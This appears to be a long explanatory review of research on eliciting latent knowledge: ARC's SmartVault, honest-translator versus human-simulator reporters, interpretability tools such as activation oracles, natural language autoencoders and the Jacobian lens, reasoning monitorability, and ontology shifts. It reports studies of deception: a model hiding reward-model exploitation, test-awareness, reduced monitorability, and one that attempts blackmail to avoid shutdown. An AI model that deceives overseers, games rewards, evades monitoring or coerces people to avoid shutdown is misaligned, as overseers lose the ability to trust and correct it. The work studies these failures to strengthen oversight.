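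The simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, which is *P* and *O* in the formulas. This model may be large, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator has to contain *c*, which gets longer the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translation is fairly short. If it represents only physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, objects, and finally people.

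To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and the translator has to cover 100 human concepts.

| Bits to translate each concept | Length of translator | Length of simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |

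With closely matching concepts, a preference for simplicity favours honesty by 900,000 bits. With badly matching ones, it favours simulation by 9,000,000.

Overseers could improve the odds of getting a translator by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are, an option Christiano and colleagues consider. The translator then needs only the concepts relevant to that question, while the simulator still needs most of a person's understanding of the world to judge what they would conclude from a video. If the question involved one concept, the translator in the illustration would be simpler than the simulator even at 100,000 bits per concept. Narrowing the question doesn't help in the worst case, because there is no obvious limit to how long one concept's translation could be. But it would help a lot if the model's versions of a few important concepts were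 only moderately different from ours.

The number of bits needed to describe a function is only a rough guide to how easily a network learns it. A network might learn a function with a long description more easily than one with a short description if it can reach the longer one by small steps from what it already computes.

### Wrong labels and ready-made simulators

The comparison assumed that all the labels are correct. When people mislabel examples, the simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores better than the translator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this while assuming that the AI and its developers represent the world with the same variables, so its results apply even when no translation between concepts is needed.

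In this setting, an answer counts as honest if the AI considers it the most probable one. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every AI that performs optimally in all circumstances will give the evaluator's answers, including the mistaken ones.

Perfect labels don't guarantee honesty either. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an engineer labels every piece of training code as correct or incorrect without making a mistake. "This code is correct" and "this engineer would call the code correct" fit the labels equally well, but only the second is true of code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that doesn't distinguish between AIs that perform equally well may produce an AI that reports either one. Friedl and colleagues' result doesn't contradict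 the argument from simplicity, because a method that favors simpler reporters does distinguish between such AIs.

The theorem about mistakes concerns AIs that perform optimally, but a real network may learn a simpler rule that makes a few errors. In the same illustration, suppose people mislabel 1% of cases and the simulator reproduces every mistake. To fit the labels equally well, the translator would need a list of exceptions, which takes about 0.08 bits per labelled case (the binary entropy of 1%). For a million labels, the list takes about 81,000 bits, much less than the 900,000 bits by which the translator is simpler when concepts match closely. Beyond about 11 million labels, the simulator becomes the simpler way to fit every label. Random mistakes wouldn't have this effect, because the simulator couldn't predict them either.

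Harris and colleagues cite some evidence that networks ignore part of their teachers' errors. In experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), strong models trained on labels from weaker ones corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes. The strong models did better after some unsupervised training related to the task, which was meant to make the relevant concept more prominent. We would expect this if an available concept makes the right answers easier to learn. But the strong models still copied some of the mistakes, and Harris and colleagues expect systematic ones to be the hardest to avoid.

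The comparison also depended on the reporter having to contain its own model of a person. A predictor trained on human writing probably has one already, and the reporter would only need to use it. If that took 5,000 bits instead of 1,000,000, the simulator would be far simpler than the 100,000-bit translator, and the translator would be simpler only if each concept took less than 50 bits to translate. So the same training on human data that gives a model our concepts may also give it a simple way to simulate us.

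However, a model that can simulate people probably already links the word "diamond" to one of its own concepts, because it needs that link to predict what people will say about diamonds they can see. Translating its beliefs into our terms might then be nearly as easy as simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues warn that if language models become harder to understand, it will be increasingly unclear whether they are using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a person would say. Experiments that try to read beliefs from a model's internal states are one way to find out.

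### Penalties and their counterexamples

Since good answers alone can't distinguish the reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for penalties on how a reporter computes its answers. They treat this as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible predictor for which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. One plausible case, even an unlikely one, defeats a method. The counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that ordinary training would produce a simulator.

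A penalty on *complexity* fails when the translation is longer than the human model, as in the last row of the table. Shared concepts remove this counterexample, unless the predictor already contains a simulator.

A penalty on *computation* could favor the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason through a person's whole model of the world. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and information about the diamond is spread across many of them, looking it up could take a lot of computation, and the reasoning that a person needs for the training cases might be fairly easy. Shared concepts would help here too, if the predictor stored its conclusion about the diamond in a few variables that were easy to find. The researchers find this penalty more hopeful than the one on complexity, and they can't rule out a clever set of training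 questions that would make simulation take much more computation than translation.

A penalty on using *downstream* variables relies on the order in which the predictor works things out. A human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor produces last. The translator could answer as soon as the predictor had worked out that a thief takes the diamond. So the penalty counts all the computation the predictor has to do before the reporter can answer, plus the reporter's own.

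The counterexample is a careful thief who first tampers with the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond, and who will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. From then on, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty may favour it. Shared concepts don't help, because the shortcut works just as well when the predictor has a single variable for "the diamond is in the vault".

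Christiano and colleagues also propose penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator would give gibberish if a predictor's internal variables were rearranged, but a simulator would still work because it needs only the actions and the video. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty if it included a check for one particular predictor and gave nonsense answers with any other. The check could be short if that predictor were simple to describe, as a simulation of many atoms under the same few laws would be.

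Finally, trainers could compare answers across scenes. If tampering is obvious in one scene and invisible in a nearly identical one, a reporter that mentions it only in the first looks suspicious. A more elaborate simulator could look consistent under every comparison people can make. Christiano and colleagues say this last counterexample is far from conclusive, because such a simulator might need more computation than telling the truth. At the time, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

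### The prize competition

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. An entry could win by getting past the counterexamples that ARC had listed so far, and ARC then gave a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals. These are some of them:

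| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's state | True answers carry useful information | The reporter uses answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, as a code |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A simulator's answer flips abruptly when a trick becomes just too fast for the camera | A small internal change, such as adding "not" to a stored sentence, can mean a large change in the world |
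| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression could keep the facts and discard clues to what people will believe | The most compact summary may be a list of what people would believe |
| Edit the predictor's state so that one answer changes, then check the other answers | Changing the real variable for the diamond should have sensible consequences | The reporter reads the edit as a coded instruction and simulates what a person would say about it |
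| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Translation is easy at the start, and each update is small | A predictor may add a completely new way of modelling the world, for which simulation is simpler |

The last proposal would benefit most from shared concepts. In its counterexample, ARC assumes that translating the predictor's new way of modelling the world needs a longer description than simulating a person. If the predictor kept our concepts as it improved, the translator would need only small updates. A reporter that began by translating honestly would then probably continue to do so, as many machine learning researchers expect of honesty learned early in training.

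Some entrants proposed extrapolating to better evaluators. They would train a model on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, tell it who gave each label, and then ask it how an evaluator better than any of these would answer. ARC objected that the model would probably learn how the labels were produced, which would not help it answer for an evaluator who had produced none.

Harris and colleagues have since tested a method of this kind in two small experiments. In one, Qwen 2.5 7B had to say whether a user had solved a one-digit addition correctly. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers asked the model to answer for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description it had not seen before. Its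 accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without the descriptions, although the model kept its habit of agreeing in three of the nine runs.

This result is promising, but the test was easy. Whenever *s* was below 1, honesty earned the most points in training, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had learned from the rewards. In the other experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B only on politically slanted writing, labelled by its slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels. But the original model, given the same request, was even-handed 82.0% of the time. The labels seem to have preserved access to a concept of even-handedness that the model already had. Neither experiment involved facts that people couldn't check.

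### Interpretations that make the labels come out true

A reporter could also read the predictor's internal state but attach the wrong meaning to our words. Training on the labels rewards any interpretation of the network under which people's answers are true, whether or not we intended it.

As with probes, more labels would rule out interpretations that fit only by luck. But adding easy cases would never rule out the interpretation that "diamond" means "the camera shows a diamond", because in easy cases the camera is always right.

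A more flexible reporter could work out what a person would say and then construct an interpretation of the network that makes that answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. Everything this reporter said would be true under its own interpretation, but it would be no more useful than a simulator.

Training on easy cases also leaves open how a concept applies to strange ones. If an operation replaced a pet dog's whole body with its mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. A reporter wouldn't learn from labels for ordinary dogs that mirroring matters to a dog's health while turning the dog around doesn't, or that a mirrored diamond is still a good diamond. Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside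 and ask only that the reporter avoid answers it clearly knows to be wrong.

If the predictor shares our concept of a diamond, some interpretation gets these cases right, but the labels also fit other interpretations. To identify the right one, trainers need evidence of how the predictor uses its internal quantities. They could train the reporter on what interpretability researchers conclude about particular parts of the network, or follow each concept from when it first appears in training. Either way, the reporter would also learn the researchers' systematic mistakes.

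### ARC's later work

The Alignment Research Center later looked for a method that wouldn't need a translation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the same vault and proposes a way to distinguish a diamond that will stay there from one that will only appear to. The method starts by explaining why the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond in ordinary cases, when the diamond is safe. If it later forecasts one for a different reason, such as a screen in front of the camera, the overseers get a warning. A computer would find and check the explanation, so nobody would have to understand it or know which variables represent the diamond. In principle, this could work even for alien representations.

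The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to find explanations of a network's behaviour while training the network. This plan needs a precise account of what counts as an explanation. ARC conjectures that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. It has drawn attention to a series of posts, including *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, in which former ARC researcher David Matolcsi discusses obstacles to the plan.

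One obstacle is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, so an explanation of the model has to include this as an unexplained fact. If the explanation also left unexplained why the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it could fail to reveal that the model was behaving well only to deceive people. ARC hopes that the procedure for finding explanations will learn which facts to leave unexplained, much as a network learns which facts to memorise. But it isn't clear why a procedure that rewards short, accurate explanations would favour one that explains good behaviour over one that assumes it.

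ARC's current goal is more limited. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, it wants methods that predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on a sample of inputs. This could matter for rare failures, since a thousand random trials will almost always miss something that happens once in a million. ARC reports fairly general methods for a class of mathematical problems that includes averages of random products. To use them in the SmartVault, ARC would still need to move from estimating how often the camera will show a diamond to detecting when it will show one for the wrong reason.

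## How well do present tools put a model's internal states into words?

While ARC looked for methods that would work in the worst case, other researchers built tools that already turn activations into readable statements. Nobody can look up what a model believes, and a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, so it is important to know how each tool's makers checked that its descriptions were true.

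### Searching for beliefs without labels

An early approach avoided human labels altogether, so that a probe couldn't learn people's mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". Exactly one version of each pair is true. If a probe gives the "yes" version a probability *p*₊ of being true and the "no" version *p*₋, their training method minimises

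loss = (*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Across six models and ten datasets, the resulting probes were about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a prompt pushed the model towards wrong answers.

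However, truth isn't the only thing that gives a low loss. The questions can be split into two groups in any way at all. If the "yes" version of each question gets a probability of 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and the "no" version gets the opposite, the loss is zero for every question.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* and showed that it causes problems in practice. When they added "banana" or "shed" to prompts at random, the method often found which word they had added. When the prompts stated the opinion of a character, Alice, it often found her opinion. The second result resembles the human simulator, the reporter that gives a person's conclusion instead of the model's, even though the method had no human labels to imitate. The method seems to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent.

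To test such methods, researchers needed models whose answers differed from their knowledge in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. Many later studies also plant a secret in a model and check whether a tool can find it. The right answer is then known, but a planted secret may be easier to read than one that arises in ordinary training.

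### Activation oracles

A probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At the placeholder, they add the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after scaling *v* to the length of *h*:

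*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v*/|*v*|

If *h* has length 10 and *v* is (3, 4), they add (6, 8).

The answers to the training questions can be checked against the text the studied model was processing. Some questions ask about the model's system prompt, some ask for a yes-or-no classification, and others ask which words came just before or after. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took about a million examples and only ten hours on one high-end chip.

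An oracle could do well on these questions by *text inversion*, in which it reconstructs the text from the activations and then answers as any reader would. An overseer could get the same correct answers by reading the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on information that was missing from the text. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

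They also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The scores may be low partly because the activations did not represent the facts robustly. The fine-tuned models could answer over 80% of the open-ended questions themselves, but they did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased these as yes-or-no questions.

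The bigger problem for oversight is that an oracle's wrong answers look like its right ones. Its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty, so it often guesses. An overseer who asked for the secret word would get a word every time, but only one in five would be right, and the overseer couldn't tell which.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training oracles on more varied conversations and on text written by the studied model, injecting activations more strongly, and using activations from several layers and tokens. It also explains that oracles are still hard to evaluate because of text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text and can thereby match a hypothetical perfect oracle.

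### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions that people can already answer, so they share the limitation of the SmartVault's reporter. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), mostly at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to avoid this limitation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts. A *verbalizer* takes one activation and writes an explanation of it in English. A *reconstructor* receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody needs to know the right explanation in advance.

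They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect. Training both parts on summaries of the text the model had been reading gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Training them for reconstruction then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

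In their case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to confirm what the explanations suggested. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English question in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

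In another case, Opus was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. This supports the explanation's account of the model planning its rhyme. But the edit itself put "mouse" into the steering vector, so the model might have responded to it even if the original explanation had been wrong about "rabbit".

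The most striking results concern whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model never stated the suspicion in the tests for destructive actions. We cannot check these figures directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making the tests more realistic lowered the rate, as we would expect if the figures tracked suspicion.

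Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think this evidence shows only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state could represent the prompt's artificial style or the formatting of benchmarks, since a state representing either would respond to the same changes as a belief about being tested.

Their more general objection is that a sentence can *identify* an activation without *describing* it truthfully. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say an explanation may claim that a text mentions a particular king when the text only refers to a historical dynasty. If the verbalizer often does this, the reconstructor can learn to treat the king's name as a sign of the dynasty. The reconstruction would then be accurate, and training would reward a false statement.

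### How often the explanations are wrong

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often NLA explanations contain unsupported claims, using four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the text that the studied model had read. The text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. But a second language model that saw only the explanations could classify the original texts with 79–86% accuracy, and could pick a text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

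One example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that an explanation can be useful even when its details are false. The text said that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it gave, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", were made up. They advise reading explanations for their themes, and they found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

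The 76–93% figure is the rate of claims that the text doesn't support, and some of those claims may be true of the model's internal state. For example, a correct claim that the model plans to end its line with "rabbit" would count as unsupported, because the plan isn't in the text. But if a tool often invents facts that we can check, we should be careful about trusting its unverifiable claims.

When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three models, confabulation and writing defects, taken together, rose as training improved reconstruction, with correlations of 0.78–0.96. They also identified information that the usual reward ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must output one point at distance 1 from the origin. If it outputs (1, 0), the squared errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. If an explanation correctly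 describes the activation as horizontal, only the first two possibilities remain. Their errors of 0 and 4 also average 2, so the explanation earns no extra reward for ruling out the other two.

Lek and colleagues therefore also gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and rewarded explanations that helped it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can tell from the word "horizontal" that the original was (1, 0). This method kept much of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in confabulation.

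*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests that resemble an auditor's work and have known answers. In one, Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking the question, it was more accurate when it read explanations of its activations than when it read the text itself. This suggests that the model represents things it can't readily report. But the verbalizer, which writes the explanations, is also a language model and may have worked out some of the answers itself. Lek and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can reflect a verbalizer's own knowledge.

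In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every score rose during the first 100 training steps. Explanations then became less informative about a book's period and about the technique behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving. Evidently, the information that helps to reproduce an activation is not always the information an auditor wants. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the explanations vague, so the researchers used this reward only in a short final phase, where it made checkable claims much more accurate.

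They also tested whether explanations could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps, whatever changes they made to the method. A related 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, which they cite, found that several activation tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

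### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Their model learned to exploit known biases in *reward models*, which score a language model's replies during training, and not to admit doing so. The auditors used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

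That is a serious limitation, because an objective might not come from any identifiable set of examples. Anthropic replayed the game with an automated auditor and a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To win, the auditor had to find the one motive behind them. It won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools.

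So the explanations contained information about the motive, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. In practice, overseers could run the auditor a hundred times, but they would then have to work out which dozen or so reports were correct. This test was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers had given the model a single motive that explained many strange habits.

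### Verbalizable representations

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, extract single words instead of sentences, which makes the results easier to check. For each token in the model's vocabulary, their *Jacobian lens* measures how much a small change to an activation would alter the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later. The effect in any one text might be peculiar to that text, so they average over a thousand texts. For layer ℓ,

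*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

where *h*_ℓ,*t* is the activation at token *t*, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. They multiply an activation by *J*_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step for scoring tokens. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts of this type, swapping in a random concept from the same category produced the answer for the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

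This is a better test of whether a label is true than reconstruction, because we can use the new word's meaning to predict how the answer should change. A label that merely identified the activation would not let us do that. The same swap from "France" to "China" also gave the right new answer to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question, ordinary swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and double-strength swaps in 101.

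Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's *J-space* component as the part that a few of these word directions, usually at most 25, can express together. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and the median for individual concepts was 6–7%.

The J-space component holds only about 7% of the variance, but it plays a large part when a model talks about a concept. When the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping only this component put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the variance was swapped instead. The small share of variance therefore doesn't show that the lens misses nine-tenths of what matters to an overseer.

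Most of what lies outside the J-space seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, but some of it is information that people would find familiar, even if the lens can't put it into words. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also represent the language somewhere that the swap didn't reach.

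The researchers also suppressed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on problems that needed two steps of reasoning fell to nearly zero. The lens is therefore most useful for behaviour the model has to reason its way to. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not pass through the J-space. Unless researchers extend it, the lens also handles only concepts that fit into one token.

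Even an accurate list of words can be hard to interpret. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before the model replied. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model considering coercion, but it never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. Similar words might appear if the model had only recognised that the scenario was set up to give it an opportunity for blackmail.

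The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the rate at which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. The words therefore name something that affected its choice. Šekrst and Geld's question about NLAs applies here too, since the words could refer to a belief about being tested or only to a sense that the story is artificial.

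### Concepts that people lack

All of these tools describe activations in existing words. If a model has a concept that people lack, an NLA can at best paraphrase it, and the Jacobian lens will show only the closest tokens. People would have to learn something new to understand such a concept.

Research on chess provides some evidence that present tools can put a model's internal states into words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaZero's preferred lines of play with worse lines it had considered. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the two, and kept those that seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

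To check whether each direction represented something that could be taught, the researchers trained a weaker network on positions chosen with that direction. They then tested whether it played more like AlphaZero in new positions of the same kind. A direction that only happened to fit the original positions should fail this test.

Four grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, but with so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice. They also learned from examples rather than a definition, so they may have acquired AlphaZero's concept or a different one that leads to similar moves.

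Chess also makes a new concept unusually easy to test, because stronger play is a sign that the student has learned something real. There would be no such test for an unfamiliar concept that a model used to judge people's motives. Overseers might learn to predict when the model applied the concept and still not know whether it corresponded to anything real.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for such concepts. A researcher adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. In their demonstrations, one new word controls the length of the model's replies, and another makes them more varied.

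People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these examples show that we can give a model a new word for something we understand. To learn a word for one of the model's own concepts, people would need examples, as the grandmasters did. They would also have to show that they could apply the word to new cases as the model does, because it would be of little use to overseers if people couldn't apply it themselves. If they succeeded, overseers could ask questions they currently can't phrase.

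### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought*. Overseers can read it without a probe or a verbalizer. The model also uses it. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. They suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its J-space.

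But a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences it, and overseers can learn more from some models' text than from others'. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has lower *monitorability* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers are less able to detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and says it holds for most output lengths.

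These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. They don't show that Astra tries to avoid detection in ordinary use, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But good behaviour in evaluations is less reassuring when the written reasoning is a weaker check on it. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

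Tools that read activations could help, but they take much more computation than monitoring written reasoning, which OpenAI does for Astra and similar models throughout their internal use. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This made it easier to notice when a model had fabricated a long passage, provided the stretch was no longer than the fabrication. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the clearest evidence of the word was at a single point, the start of the model's reply.

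## Can goals be specified in human terms?

Tools that put a model's states into words help overseers check what it is doing. Giving a model a goal requires translation in the other direction. People have to connect a human concept, such as "diamond", to something in the model's ontology that the model will then pursue. The connection also has to last when the model finds a better way to represent the world.

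### Carrying a goal over to a new ontology

The builders of a diamond maximiser could state its goal in terms of atoms, but they would need a rule for restating that goal once the agent learned about nuclei. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was an early attempt at such a rule. The agent in the paper has a model of the world and a utility function *U*, which gives each state in that model a number for how good it is. When the agent adopts a new model, *U* isn't defined on the new states.

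De Blanc's solution is a map *φ* from each new state to a probability distribution over the old ones. The agent evaluates a new state *s*′ by translating it into old states and averaging their utilities:

*U*_new(*s*′) = sum over old states *s* of *φ*(*s* | *s*′) · *U*(*s*)

Suppose an agent guards a vault, and its old model has only two states: "diamond on the pedestal", worth 1, and "pedestal empty", worth 0. The agent then learns that a thief can leave a fake, so the first state splits into "real diamond" and "fake diamond". If *φ* maps both to "diamond on the pedestal" with certainty, each has a utility of 1·1 + 0·0 = 1. If *φ* mapped the fake to "pedestal empty", the fake would be worth 0, which is what the owner would want. The fake's utility therefore depends on how the agent chooses *φ*.

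De Blanc chooses it by asking how well each model can stand in for the other. He also looks for a reverse map, *φ*⁻¹, from old states to new ones. To predict the result of an action, the agent can translate its current state into the old model with *φ*, work out there what the action would do, and translate the result back with *φ*⁻¹. This roundabout prediction should match the new model's own, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings for states that the maps match up. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

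*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = sum over outcomes *i* of *P*(*i*) · log₂(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

where *P* is one model's prediction and *Q* is the approximation that goes through the other model. It is zero when the two agree. The best pair of maps has the smallest total.

In the vault, the camera shows a diamond whether the diamond is real or fake. If *φ* maps the fake to "diamond on the pedestal" with a probability of only 0.5, the old model predicts a picture of a diamond half the time, and the mismatch is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. With a probability of 1, the mismatch disappears. The sensor readings therefore favour the map that makes a fake as valuable as a real diamond, because the method is based only on the best fit between predictions and not on what the owner wanted.

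De Blanc tested his method on a simpler case, in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten computer searches, *φ* matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, which agrees with common sense.

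The goal was easy, however, because it concerned a square the agent could recognise by sight. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the new middle square would have been worth 0.503, a compromise the original goal did not specify. De Blanc also remarks that translating into the old model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the end squares, but the middle square comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time.

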